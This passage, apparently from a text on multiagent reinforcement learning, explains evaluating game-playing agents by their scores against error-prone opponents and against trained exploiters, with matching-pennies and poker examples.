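An evaluator can measure both how well an agent exploits mistakes and how exploitable it is. Exploitation can be shown as a curve of the agent's score against opponents at several precisions, from random play to nearly perfect play. The opponents can come from a network like the one in Albatross's first stage, which plays the QRE at any λ. Raising the sampling temperature T of a strong program is easier, but the resulting mistakes may not depend on payoffs as they do in a QRE. Opponents that err at a fixed rate are also worth including, since some of these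 reversed the result in the network-security tests. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise scores agents against a population of varied skill and recommends more than one measure.

A serious weakness may not show up in the first curve. In matching pennies, suppose Column plays its part of the QRE at λ = 0, 1, 5 and 100. Row earns 4.50, 2.82, 1.05 and 0.90 by always playing Up, and 2.50, 1.75, 0.97 and 0.90 by playing the Nash mixture. Always playing Up does at least as well at every precision, yet a Column that adapts can reduce its earnings to zero. None of these opponents exploits that weakness, even at λ = 100, because each follows a strategy computed for a Row that mixes.

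The second curve therefore shows how well the agent does against an opponent trained to beat it. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes how to train one. Once the agent is frozen, beating it becomes a single-player learning problem, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. The paper's exploiter combines a neural network with tree search and uses the frozen agent's move probabilities to infer its hidden cards.

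Their results show that matches between agents can understate how exploitable an agent is. In Leduc hold'em, a strong CFR program won 0.72 chips a game from a weaker learning agent, while the trained exploiter won about 2.2 out of a possible 2.4 or so. In a simplified version of no-limit poker, the exploiter found 99% of the possible winnings against a random player but only 69% against one that always calls. A trained exploiter therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and its failure to beat an agent doesn't prove that the agent can't be exploited.

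Timbers and colleagues also recommend looking at how much training the exploiter needs. A chess program that loses only to one obscure line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns, but an exploiter needs far more training to beat it. The second curve should therefore plot the exploiter's winnings against the number of training games, with the same exploiter and training budget for every agent. In games that aren't zero-sum, the evaluator must also decide whether the exploiter maximises its own payoff or minimises the agent's.

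If one agent scores higher against noisy opponents and another is harder to exploit, the choice between them depends on how much opponents can learn about the agent. The far end of the second curve matters most for a public agent that anyone can play a million times. If the agent meets each opponent only once and its past games are private, the first curve is a better guide.
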